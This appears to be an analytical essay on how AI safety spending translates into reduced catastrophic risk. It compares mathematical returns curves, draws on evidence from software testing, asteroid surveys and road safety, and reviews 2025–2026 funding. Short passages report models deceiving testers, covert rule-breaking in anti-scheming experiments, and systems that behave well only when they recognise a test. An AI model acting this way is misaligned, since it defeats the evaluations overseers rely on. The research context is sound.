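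If the research is finished before the danger begins, and H₀ is the cumulative hazard without it, the probability of catastrophe is

R = 1 − exp(−H₀ · e^(−K))

The marginal return to knowledge is H·e^(−H), where H is the remaining cumulative hazard. This gives the S-shaped curve seen earlier, when each billion dollars halved the hazard. The curve is steepest when H is 1, which corresponds to a risk of 63 percent. When the risk R is below about 10 percent, it nearly equals H, so halving the hazard roughly halves the risk.

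The formula doesn't specify how K depends on spending, so it doesn't yet give a returns curve in dollars. At low risk, it becomes the exponential without a floor if K grows in proportion to spending, and the power law if K grows with the logarithm of spending. If K grows with the square root of spending, the curve lies between the two. Much of the disagreement about the shape of risk reduction is therefore about how knowledge grows with spending.

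### The logistic success curve

On a logistic curve, effort adds to the log-odds of success, as in Forethought's model. If p is the probability of success and E is effort,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + kE)))

and the marginal return is k·p(1 − p). This curve would arise if safety work had to reach some unknown standard of quality. Research steadily raises the quality, and the chance that it is high enough follows an S-curve, provided that our uncertainty about the remaining gap has a particular bell shape.

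*Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a fictional dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses the idea to explain why extra effort may achieve almost nothing. An investor hopes that some advice could raise a trading-drone company's chance of making a secure product from 0 to 10 percent, though the company's leader doesn't take security seriously. A security expert replies that effort multiplies the odds of success instead of adding percentage points. If the odds against success are 1,000,000 to 1, advice that multiplies the odds of success by five reduces the odds against it to 200,000 to 1, and failure is still almost certain.

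The expert is more hopeful about projects that start with a 15 percent chance of success, which the same fivefold improvement in the odds raises to 47 percent. This gain is about 80,000 times as large in percentage points, although the two improvements are equal in log-odds. *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021) describes how log-odds stretch the scale near zero and one, making small but important differences between extreme probabilities visible.

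Yudkowsky's argument depends on effort multiplying the odds of survival, and the hazard formula gives a very different answer. Survival is e^(−H), so cutting the hazard H to a fifth replaces the chance of survival with its fifth root. A chance of one in a million becomes 6 percent, compared with 0.0005 percent on the logistic curve. The hazard formula suits a danger with many separate chances to fail, where each protection helps against all of them, while the logistic curve suits a single requirement that the work either meets or misses. Someone who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain therefore needs to know which formula fits before deciding that more research is futile.

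Another reply is that nobody knows our place on the curve. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the odds are a million to one against success, and a 10 percent chance that the probability of success is 15 percent. The fivefold improvement in the odds then raises the chance of success by an average of 3.2 percentage points, nearly all of it from the 15 percent case. A funder who was certain of the million-to-one odds would expect a gain of only 0.0004 percentage points.

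This is consistent with Forethought's result that, for a given average probability, uncertainty always reduces the expected effect of effort. The average here is 1.5 percent. If the funder knew that the probability was exactly 1.5 percent, the same improvement would gain 5.6 points, so the uncertainty reduces the effect.

Uncertainty thus makes the curve flatter, with higher returns near the ends and lower in the middle. In an extreme case, every value of the log-odds from a million to one against success to a million to one in favour is equally likely. A fivefold improvement in the odds then raises the chance of success by about 6 percentage points, compared with 33 for someone who is sure that the odds are even. Each further fivefold improvement adds about the same amount until even the worst case has a real chance of success.

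How far this answers Yudkowsky depends on how likely a funder thinks the hopeful case is. A pessimist with detailed arguments for near-certain failure might give it a 0.1 percent chance, which would make the expected gain only 0.03 points.

### The weakest link

All of these formulas treat safety knowledge as a single quantity. If safety depends on the least-solved of n problems, the relevant quantity is

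K = min(K₁, K₂, …, Kₙ)

where each K measures progress on one problem. An opponent who looks for the weakest point would make this formula true. The security expert in MIRI's dialogue says that builders must make every part exposed to an attacker robust, along with every part that interacts with it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) describes breaches as having an "OR-of-ANDs" structure, in which an attacker needs only one path to succeed, though every step on that path has to work. The same would hold for a barrier meant to contain a very capable AI system.

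Extra spending lowers risk only if it goes to the least-solved problem. The curve for total spending therefore depends on how funders divide the money. If they always support the least-solved of five similar problems, the curve keeps the shape it would have for one problem, but every gain costs five times as much. If they support only the problem closest to a solution, the curve is flat.

A pure weakest-link formula, in which the worst route alone sets the total risk, is an extreme case. Suppose there are five routes to catastrophe, one with a probability of 10 percent and the others with 1 percent each. If the routes are independent, the total risk is 13.5 percent, and halving the four small risks lowers it to 11.8 percent. Under the weakest-link formula, halving them would not lower the total risk.

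Cook and Corlouer's model can represent the cases between these extremes. It combines research Q and influence over AI developers I into preparedness:

preparedness = (g · Q^ρ + (1 − g) · I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where g is the weight on research and ρ sets how well one can replace the other. Let g be one half, with 9 units of research and 1 of influence. If ρ is 1, preparedness is 5, and doubling research raises it by 90 percent. If ρ is −1, preparedness is 1.8 and the same research raises it by only 5 percent. As ρ becomes more and more negative, preparedness approaches 1, the smaller of the two stocks, and more research adds nothing.

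### Fitting the formulas to the same evidence

As an invented example, suppose risk is 10 percent at today's spending and would be 9 percent if spending doubled. Those two numbers are enough to fit each formula, once we choose a floor for the exponential.

| Formula | Risk at 4 times today's spending | At 10 times | At 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 8.0% | 6.7% | 3.4% |
| Power law | 8.1% | 7.0% | 5.0% |
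| Exponential, no floor | 7.3% | 3.9% | Near zero |
| Exponential, 5 percent floor | 7.6% | 5.7% | 5.0% |
| Hazard scaled by e^(−K), with K growing as the square root of spending | 7.7% | 5.7% | 0.9% |

The logistic curve does not need a separate row because, at risks this low, its predictions are almost the same as those of two other formulas. At ten times today's spending, it gives 3.8 percent if each dollar adds the same amount to the log-odds, close to the exponential without a floor, and 7.0 percent if each doubling does, close to the power law. The weakest-link formula has no row either, because its predictions depend on how funders divide the money.

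Only the logarithm gives probabilities outside the range of 0 to 100 percent at a level of spending that matters. It reaches zero risk at about 1,000 times today's spending, so it is usable for a tenfold expansion but doubtful well before a thousandfold one. The power law exceeds 100 percent only when spending is less than about a four-millionth of today's. The exponentials and the hazard formula stay within the range at every level of spending, but using the exponential without a floor means assuming that research can remove practically all of the risk at a hundred times today's spending.

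The two measurements cannot show which formula is right, because all five fit them exactly. A third measurement at 1.5 times today's spending would hardly help, since the predictions there differ by less than 0.1 percentage points. Even at four times today's spending they differ by at most 0.8 points, and nobody can measure the risk of an AI catastrophe that precisely. Small errors in the original figures also change the predictions. If doubling the spending lowered the risk to 9.5 percent instead of 9, the power law would predict 8.4 percent at ten times today's spending instead of 7.0.

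Forecasters make this kind of mistake even with quantities they can count. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes how official forecasters predicted every year that growth in solar power would level off, while deployment kept growing at the same rate. It also describes a Wharton team that fitted several curves to a graph of AI capabilities in early 2026. The next model departed from the path the team thought likely.

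The formulas give different forecasts of how much further spending would lower the risk, which matters for funding decisions. At ten times today's spending, adding an amount equal to today's total would lower the risk by about 0.1 percentage points on the power law and 0.4 on the exponential without a floor. At a hundred times today's spending, the power law and the exponential with a floor both give a risk of 5.0 percent. A further tenfold increase would lower it to 3.5 percent on the power law, but would leave it at 5.0 percent if the floor is real.

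Even a tenfold increase in spending might not show which formula is right. Between today's spending and ten times that amount, the exponential with a 5 percent floor and the square-root version of the hazard formula differ by at most about 0.3 percentage points. At a hundred times today's spending, the exponential gives a risk of 5 percent and the square-root version gives less than 1 percent.

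## What do other fields that pay for safety show?

Unlike AI safety, some older fields have records of both the effort they put into safety and the danger that remains. Software testing has one of the clearest curves relating the two, and it resembles the work of AI safety researchers who search models for flaws.

### Software testing

Suppose a bug causes a failure in a fraction r of random tests, and programmers fix it as soon as it appears. The chance that it survives t tests is about e^(−rt). But bugs, like other hidden flaws, vary widely in how easy they are to find. Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy’s law, the fitness of evolving species*, show that for such a mixture the exponentials add up to

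failure rate ≈ k/t

where k is a constant. After t tests, programmers have fixed nearly all the bugs that appear much more often than once in t tests, and much rarer bugs seldom cause trouble. Most remaining failures therefore come from bugs with r close to 1/t. If the values of r are spread evenly over powers of ten, there are about as many such bugs at every stage, each ten times rarer than those at the stage before.

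An invented example is a program with 50 bugs, ten in each of five groups. Bugs in the first group appear once in 10 tests, those in the second once in 100, and so on up to once in 100,000. The last column shows a program whose 50 bugs all appear once in 100 tests.

| Tests so far | Bugs left, mixed program | Failures per 100 tests, mixed program | Failures per 100 tests, identical bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
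| 100 | 33 | 4.7 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 23 | 0.47 | 0.002 |
| 10,000 | 13 | 0.046 | Practically none |

In the mixed program, each tenfold increase in testing removes ten more bugs, so returns measured in bugs removed are logarithmic. The failure rate follows a power law with an exponent of −1, so each doubling of tests halves it and cuts the gain from one more test to a quarter of its previous value.

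The 1/t pattern first appeared in the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems. Brady and colleagues prove that, under assumptions they consider often reasonable, testing cannot do better. Very high reliability therefore takes a great deal of testing. A program that runs 10,000 hours between failures needs at least about 10,000 hours of it, and reaching one failure in a billion hours would take about 114,000 years on a single machine. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical testing can't feasibly establish the reliability of life-critical software.

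The 1/t rule also assumes that the tests stay statistically the same. In the experience of Brady and colleagues, a debugging team soon reaches diminishing returns, but a new tester who takes over the "tested" software often finds important bugs quickly. The first team's low failure rate therefore depended partly on which tests it ran.

### Bug bounties

Many companies now pay outsiders for each bug they report. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 of these bounty programmes on HackerOne. The number of bugs found each week fell roughly as t^(−0.4), where t is the time since the programme's launch. If that rate continues, doubling a programme's age multiplies its total finds by about 1.5. These figures don't measure the return on constant effort, because bug hunters leave for newer programmes with easier bugs, and the study had no record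 of the hours they worked.

Bug bounty programmes with twice as many researchers found about 2.1 times as many bugs, which looks like slightly increasing returns. But each researcher's chance of finding another bug in the same programme fell faster than the rewards rose. Maillart and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of researchers' skills, and advise companies to recruit newcomers instead of trying to keep their best researchers.

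That advice fits the experience of new testers, but the figure of 2.1 is weak evidence about what extra recruits would achieve, because popular or badly written software may attract more researchers and also contain more bugs. The researchers in this study were human, and the effect of AI bug-finders depends on how they search. A tool that runs familiar tests more cheaply moves a company further along the same curve, while one that searches in unfamiliar ways is more like a new tester, with new bugs to find.

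### Asteroid surveys

Astronomers who look for dangerous asteroids have a rough idea of how many they have missed. Stokes, Barbee and colleagues (2017), in *Report of the Near-Earth Object Science Definition Team*, estimate that about 934 objects larger than a kilometre come near the Earth's orbit, along with about 25,000 larger than 140 metres, roughly the size that can destroy a city.

Congress told NASA to find 90 percent of kilometre-sized near-Earth objects by 2008. The National Academies' *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) reports that the agency was close by 2009, when the government was spending only about $4 million a year on the search. NASA missed its next goal, to find 90 percent of objects larger than 140 metres by 2020, despite the tenfold budget increase described in the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards*. The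 Planetary Society's *NEO Surveyor, protecting Earth from dangerous asteroids* puts the share found at 43 percent and the time needed to find the rest at another 30 years at the current rate.

The 30-year figure assumes that astronomers keep finding the same number of objects each year. If they found the same fraction of the remaining objects each year, as on a saturating exponential, the job would take about 60 years. Discoveries with a fixed set of telescopes probably do slow down. *Predictions of the LSST Solar System Yield* (2025) predicts that a ten-year survey at the Rubin Observatory in Chile will make a large share of its discoveries in the first two years. A better instrument starts a new curve. Grav (2023), in *The NEO Surveyor Near Earth Asteroid Known Object Model*, expects a planned space telescope to raise the share of objects found from 38 to 76 percent in five years.

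Returns to asteroid searches diminish much faster when measured by risk reduced than by asteroids found, because the largest asteroids are both the easiest to see and the most dangerous. Stokes and colleagues estimate that finding 90 percent of the objects above 140 metres would cost between $750 million and $2 billion, and would reduce expected casualties from unwarned impacts from about 180 a year to fewer than 80. About 95 percent of the 180 would come from large impacts that disrupt the climate, even though astronomers have already found most of the large asteroids. Much of the value of searching for smaller objects therefore comes from finding the remaining large ones in the same search.

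Asteroid surveys lower expected casualties without changing any orbits, because nearly every object they find turns out to be harmless. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) notes that no known object has a meaningful chance of hitting the Earth. Finding one that did would save lives only if someone then deflected it or moved people out of the way.

### Deaths averted on the road

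Road safety has a longer record of money spent and lives saved. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) estimates how much safety equipment added each year to the cost of buying and fuelling American cars and light trucks, and how many deaths it prevented. Dividing the added cost by the number of deaths prevented gives the following costs per death prevented, in 2019 dollars.

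| Year | Cost | Deaths averted | Cost per death averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | $4.3 billion | 812 | $5.2 million |
| 1980 | $6.5 billion | 4,576 | $1.4 million |
| 1990 | $13.0 billion | 11,806 | $1.1 million |
| 2000 | $27.6 billion | 22,247 | $1.2 million |
| 2010 | $30.5 billion | 26,645 | $1.1 million |
| 2019 | $38.1 billion | 40,099 | $0.95 million |

The cost per death averted by car safety devices fell steeply and then levelled off, while research effort per year of life saved rose for cancer and heart disease. Buyers pay for a safety device when the car is new, but it protects people for as long as the car stays on the road, so the first years include most of the cost and little of the benefit. The table therefore does not show that later devices were better purchases.

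Adoption also improved long after the spending, as people began to use seat belts they already had. About 11 percent of drivers wore them around 1980, compared with about 91 percent of adults in front seats in 2019. *Cost Per Life Saved by the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (Kahane, 2004) gives increased belt use as the main reason the cost per life saved fell between 1968 and 2002.

Early cost figures would have misled a funder. By Kahane's narrower count, the programme cost $8.9 million per life saved in 1968 and $3.5 million in 1970, in 2002 dollars. When Kahane wrote, the Department of Transportation considered $3 million per life saved acceptable, so the programme would have failed that test in each of its first three years. By 2002 the cost had fallen to $544,000. These are average costs, not marginal ones, and they include devices with no measured benefit, such as seat-back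 locks in two-door cars.

### Computer security and the 37 percent rule

A well-known piece of advice about computer security budgets depends on the assumed shape of the returns curve. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, ask how much a firm should spend to protect a set of data. Let v be the chance that an attack succeeds without extra security, and let L be the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance of an attack. The expected loss without extra security is vL. If the firm spends z, the chance that an attack succeeds falls to S, and the net benefit is (v − S)·L − z.

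Gordon and Loeb consider two formulas for S, which they call breach functions:

S = v / (αz + 1)^β

S = v^(αz + 1)

Here α and β measure how productive the spending is, with β at least 1. The first function is a power law, and the second is an exponential, since it equals v·e^(−cz) with c = α·ln(1/v).

The net benefit for the exponential is greatest at z = ln(c·vL)/c. That spending, as a share of the expected loss, is ln(y)/y, where y = c·vL. The share peaks at 1/e, or about 37 percent, when y = e, so a firm with an expected loss of $1 million should never spend more than $368,000. The 37 percent cap also holds for the power law, where it falls to 25 percent if β is 1.

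The exponential version also implies that some data isn't worth protecting. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, with a potential loss of $400,000, the firm should spend nothing if v is below about 10 percent or above about 70 percent. Above 70 percent, security spending lowers the risk too slowly to pay for itself.

The 37 percent rule does not hold when the breach function is S-shaped. Suppose the expected loss is $1 million and spending z removes a share z⁴/(z⁴ + h⁴) of that loss, where h is the cost of removing half. The table compares the best budget on this curve with the best budget on an exponential curve that has the same h.

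| Cost of removing half the risk | Best budget, exponential | Best budget, S-shaped |
|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | $362,000 | $475,000 |
| $500,000 | $236,000 | $685,000 |
| $600,000 | $125,000 | Nothing |

As protection becomes more expensive, the firm on the exponential curve gradually cuts its budget. The firm on the S-shaped curve should increase its budget until protection becomes so expensive that it should spend nothing. If h is $500,000, a manager on the S-shaped curve who follows the 37 percent rule spends $368,000 to prevent $227,000 in expected losses. Spending nothing would be better for the firm than following the rule, and spending $685,000 would be better than either.

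Diminishing returns alone do not guarantee the 37 percent cap either. Gordon and Loeb left that question open, and other breach functions that meet their assumptions can justify spending half of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb chose their two functions for mathematical convenience, not because the functions fit records of real breaches. They also assume that new security has no fixed cost, and they exclude catastrophic losses. The cap is therefore a poor guide to spending on AI safety. Their model also holds the chance of an attack fixed, but a firm usually has reason to spend considerably more if attackers choose their targets after seeing the defences.

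### Where the comparison with AI fails

Road-safety researchers can count thousands of deaths a year, and programmers can see their software crash. Asteroid impacts are rare, but astronomers can survey the sky and estimate roughly how many objects remain undiscovered. AI safety researchers can count small failures, such as a model deceiving a tester, but they have no catastrophes to count and no estimate of how many undiscovered flaws could cause one.

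Fewer small failures do not necessarily mean a lower risk of catastrophe, because testing removes the common flaws first. A flaw that appears once in a billion uses has a 99.9 percent chance of going undetected in a million random tests. If people use the system a billion times a day, the flaw will appear about once a day.

The hazards in these fields also change more slowly than those from AI. Estimates of how often asteroids hit the Earth have stayed broadly similar since the 1950s. AI systems are becoming more capable and more widely used, and each new model may bring new flaws. Even if the 1/t rule held for AI, a hundredfold increase in use would require a hundred times as much testing to keep the number of failures per year constant. The rule may not hold for a system that can recognise a test and behave well during it, because its behaviour in testing would not be a fair sample of its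 behaviour in use.

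## What has been measured about AI safety research itself?

Funding is the best-measured part of AI safety research, but even its total depends on what each source counts. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a survey of grantmakers by a platform that also makes grants, lists 13 funders. Together they gave about $570 million in 2025 and are expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026.

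| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What the 2026 figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Commitments, some covering two or three years |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | An estimate that includes biological and cyber defence |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | A target from a hiring page that Longview later removed |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | An upper limit for all its causes, some outside AI |
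| Astralis Foundation | Not listed | $100 million | A plan, with more than $60 million raised by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Grants from its main round, some outside AI |
| Seven others | $32 million | $138 million | A mixture of grants made, plans and estimates |

Some of this money appears twice, for example when Coefficient Giving pays BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that then makes its own small grants. Figures for a single funder can also differ. Coefficient Giving puts its 2025 commitments to technical safety, security and training at $351 million, while Manifund's figure for Coefficient Giving is $409 million. Manifund's figure includes a fund for other catastrophic risks and comes from Coefficient Giving's public database, which omits some large AI grants.

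A commitment of $1 billion in 2026 also does not pay for $1 billion of research that year, because grants can cover several years. Coefficient Giving recently approved more than $70 million for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, to spend over two years, and $68 million for the research group Epoch AI to spend over three.

The table leaves out government programmes and research funded by AI companies. The British government's AI Security Institute runs an alignment research fund of more than £27 million, but foundations and companies contribute to it, so including it would count some money twice.

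### People and computing power

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025 and 500 on related work such as policy. The same author's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. One reader replied that the new count misses dozens of organisations. Both counts predate this year's jump in funding, so they don't measure how many researchers that money has added.

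Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). This is the most specific figure for the companies, but the total it is based on excludes the compute that serves customers, so safety's share of all Anthropic's compute is lower. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes plans for outside evaluators to monitor such figures.

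A share of compute is a poor measure of effort. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model. A team of 50 people studying small models might use less compute in a month than a large training run uses in a day.

Two better-known numbers that Gan cites don't show whether Anthropic's 6 percent is high or low, because they are shares of different things. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, a fixed stock, to aligning superintelligent AI over four years. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a share of money, calling for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

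### The money expected from the AI listings

The 2026 totals may soon look small. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. The company also plans to put 5 percent of its shares, about $75 billion, into a public benefit fund. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation's 26 percent stake in OpenAI is worth about $130 billion.

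These are stocks of wealth, and only a fraction will become grants in any year. Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's chief executive projected a similar figure, $40 billion. Both figures cover all causes. If 5 percent of Ransohoff's total went to AI safety, it would double what Manifund's funders expect to give in 2026.

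The true share could be much smaller. Anthropic says that its safety research will continue inside the company and that the new fund is for other kinds of giving, perhaps including help for workers who lose their jobs to AI. Many of its employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Stan adds that the money depends on the value of AI companies, so funding for outside scrutiny of them would shrink if their share prices fell.

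Grantmakers doubt that they could spend such sums quickly. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide do this work. To distribute $1.85 billion in a year, each would have to direct $31 million to $62 million on average. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money might take years to deploy. 80,000 Hours may have an interest in saying so, because its main funder, Coefficient Giving, is hiring grantmakers, but the amount each grantmaker would have to direct makes the warning plausible.

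One response is to make larger grants. In Coefficient Giving's public database, the average grant from its main AI fund was $1.7 million in 2025 and $3.2 million among the 2026 grants published by November. The foundation also encourages its strongest grantees to plan for more compute and higher salaries. Higher pay could bring in people who would otherwise work on AI capabilities, though Goolsbee's findings suggest that part of the extra money will go to existing researchers. The total for Manifund's funders may more than triple in one year, much faster than the NIH budget grew when it doubled.

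### Papers and citations

Counting papers is the obvious way to measure what safety spending produces. In *How much of AI labs research is safety*, Finke collected 59 research posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, and used a language model to classify each as safety work or not by its title. The share of safety work appeared to fall steadily at Anthropic, while it rose at OpenAI.

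Readers soon found problems with the count. It missed much of Anthropic's alignment work, which Anthropic publishes on a separate site. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to chatbots, which lowers its safety share. All three companies leave most of their research on making language models more capable unpublished, so a company could raise its apparent safety share by publishing even less of it. Finke describes the result as an accurate measurement of something with a doubtful connection to the quantity of interest.

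Even in a complete count of papers, a minor variation on an old test would count the same as a method that every developer adopts. Citations only partly separate the two, because they measure attention from other authors, and a company can use a safety method in an unreleased model without publishing anything that cites it. The adoption that matters most for risk is therefore among the hardest to see from outside.

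### Benchmark scores

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, come closer to measuring the behaviour of AI systems. For *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues ran dozens of language models through tests of general ability, combined each model's results into one capability score, and checked how closely scores on safety benchmarks correlated with it. Many correlated strongly, including those on a popular test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. A developer could therefore report better safety scores just by training a larger model.

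This is a serious problem for estimating a returns curve. Spending on safety and capability both rose over the period, so anyone who plotted safety spending against those benchmark scores would credit safety researchers with gains that came from more compute. The remedy is to compare models of similar capability, with and without the safety method.

The MASK benchmark, which some of the same researchers released in 2025, tries to separate honesty from accuracy. It uses a neutral question to establish what a model believes, then puts the model under pressure to say something else. A model with little knowledge can still score well by reporting its beliefs truthfully. Larger models were more accurate on this test but not more honest.

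Experiments on a single method can measure more because they have a proper comparison. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about a set of rules against deception before it acted. In their tests, covert rule-breaking fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the models often recognised that they were being tested, and the experiments showed that this awareness reduced the bad behaviour, so the method probably did less in ordinary use than the scores imply. Funders have since taken an interest in this problem. Manifund's bulletin mentions a $5 million fund from the data company Mercor that lists models' awareness of evaluation among its interests.

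### What funders think the next dollar buys

AI safety research has no reliable measure of output, so the closest available substitute for an observed marginal return is the judgment of grantmakers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, largely financed by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, collects these judgments as curves. For each applicant, each of the fund's recommenders estimates how valuable another dollar would be after a given amount of funding. A computer then allocates a budget in small steps, giving each step to the applicant whose next dollar is rated most valuable.

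Suppose one applicant's curve starts at 10 units of value per dollar and falls in a straight line to zero at $1 million, while another's starts at 6 and falls in a straight line to zero at $3 million. With $1 million to give, the procedure splits the money equally, and the last dollar is worth 5 units. With $2 million, the last dollar is worth 3.3 units and the total value is 64 percent higher. Adding up the curves this way gives a returns curve for the whole budget. In this example, that curve flattens more slowly than a logarithm at first, then stops rising at $4 million.

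The procedure works properly only when the curves slope downwards. If an applicant needed $5 million before achieving anything, its first dollar would be worth nothing, and the computer would never reach the useful part of the curve. The method builds in diminishing returns, so it can't be evidence for them. Each recommender also uses their own units, which have no fixed relation to risk.

The fund's recommenders had more to recommend than the organisers expected. They recommended $34 million across 88 grants in 2025 and $63 million across 115 in the main round of 2026. The 2026 total was more than twice the top of the fund's forecast, and one track with a forecast of $2 million to $4 million ended at $31 million. But Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who also finances Coefficient Giving, joined as a second funder and paid for almost half of the round. The increase may therefore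 be better evidence of the funders' willingness to pay than of the quality of the extra projects. Not all of the money is for AI, since *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts AI's share of the 2025 money at about 86 percent.

In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026, published a list of fictional but representative grants, ordered by how much money it would have to raise before it could pay for them. Donors could judge whether the projects near the bottom still seemed worthwhile. The list ranked the projects by priority but did not estimate how much better one was than another.

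Small funding rounds also show how much approved work goes unfunded. Manifund reports that a new programme called grantmaking.ai received 581 applications in 2026. Its reviewers endorsed 91 projects, and it gave $1 million to 33. At the same average grant size, funding all 91 would have cost about $2.8 million, nearly three times as much. Nobody knows yet how much any of these projects will achieve.

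Judgments from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, are mixed. Favaloro, who made technical safety grants there when it was called Open Philanthropy, blamed slow growth on a shortage of grantmakers, but also wrote that searches for missed opportunities had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding. More recently, the foundation's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* stated that Coefficient Giving can typically offer outside donors grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grant of Good Ventures, its main source of money.

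That ratio could not exist if funders spent all AI safety money on a single list of opportunities in order of quality. Coefficient Giving attributes it partly to Good Ventures being poorly placed to support some areas and organisations. If an area open to Good Ventures and a neglected one had the same logarithmic curve, a ratio of 2 to 5 would mean that the open area had received 2 to 5 times as much money, or 4 to 25 times as much with square-root returns. Coefficient Giving gave the figure in an appeal to donors, so it had a reason to make the opportunities sound attractive. Even so, the figure suggests that a new donor's marginal return depends on which restrictions that donor shares with existing funders.

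### The price of a hundredth of a percentage point

Some researchers estimate the cost of reducing existential risk directly, without estimating the intermediate steps. Shulman and Thornley estimate that $400 billion would reduce the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, which implies a cost of at most $40 billion per 0.01 percentage points. Their estimate is a judgment about a broad programme against several kinds of catastrophe.

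In Cook and Corlouer's model, the price for AI alone is far lower. Raising the starting fund from $400 million to $4 billion costs about $1.6 million per hundredth of a point, and raising it from $4 billion to $40 billion costs about $10 million per hundredth. These figures only approximate the price of reducing risk, because the model's score discounts later successes.

The highest and lowest of these prices differ by a factor of 25,000. At $40 billion per hundredth of a percentage point, the $1.85 billion expected in 2026 would lower the risk by about 0.0005 percentage points. At $1.6 million, it would lower it by almost 12 percentage points. Neither price is based on an observed reduction in risk, and most of the gap comes from the assumptions. Shulman and Thornley start from a total risk below 2 percent and want a figure that sceptics could accept, whereas Cook and Corlouer assume that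 AI has a large chance of going badly and that research can greatly influence the outcome.

People sometimes quote willingness to pay as if it were a cost. Jones's valuation of $100,000 per person for avoiding a 1 percent risk implies that Americans together should be willing to pay around $340 billion for each hundredth of a percentage point. Even the $40 billion price would be a bargain by that standard, but the valuation doesn't measure what researchers can deliver for the money.

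### Why a direct estimate is out of reach

Waiting for results would not help much, because the absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence that safety research works. If the research halved the annual risk of a catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, the chance of ten years without one would rise from about 90 to 95 percent. Ten years without one would therefore be only about 1.05 times as likely if the research had worked as if it had achieved nothing.

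There is also no control group. Researchers can compare a model trained with a safety method to one trained without it, but they can't compare a world that spent $1 billion on safety with an otherwise identical world that spent $100 million. Companies read each other's published work, so even a developer that pays for no safety research may benefit from it. Funders pick the teams they expect to succeed, so comparing funded and unfunded groups is misleading, as it is in medical research.

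Delays between spending and results make rapid growth especially hard to interpret. If spending triples every year and results take two years to appear, dividing this year's results by this year's spending understates output per dollar by a factor of nine. A critic in 2026 could conclude that returns had collapsed, when most of the money had been spent too recently to produce results.

Finally, measuring the return on safety spending requires deciding which spending counts. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, describes the extra compute used to monitor the company's models for dangerous behaviour. Monitoring protects people, but it isn't research, and a company that included it could report a safety share several times Anthropic's without learning anything new. Separating safety research from capability research is even harder, because a method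 that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to customers.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose rules for drawing that line, along with audits of companies' records of their computing jobs. They argue that thorough audits could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6 percent of a company's compute, the error could be as large as everything Anthropic reported spending on safety.

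## How does the curve change when AI systems do the research?

Every estimate so far of how research responds to money comes from fields where people did the work. Trained people are scarce, so part of a larger budget goes to higher pay. AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, loosen this limit because a funder can get more labour from them by buying more computing power. Chen, Wen and Kirchner estimate in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that an automated researcher costs about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers.

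AI safety uses a small share of the world's compute, so the field can double its purchases without raising the price much. Doubling the budget for AI agents therefore buys about twice as many hours of work, whereas doubling a payroll might add only 9 percent more researchers if their supply is as tight as that of American inventors. But the research may then run short of other things, such as chips for experiments, ideas worth testing, or people who can check the results.

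### Cheap labour and scarce experiments

Let C be the compute used for experiments and L the research labour, whether human or AI. Economists often combine two such inputs into research effort, F, with the formula

F = (½·C^ρ + ½·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Cook and Corlouer's formula for preparedness has the same form. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If labour becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimising laboratory uses σ percent more compute per worker. When σ is below 1, labour and compute are poor substitutes, and the scarcer one holds back the research.

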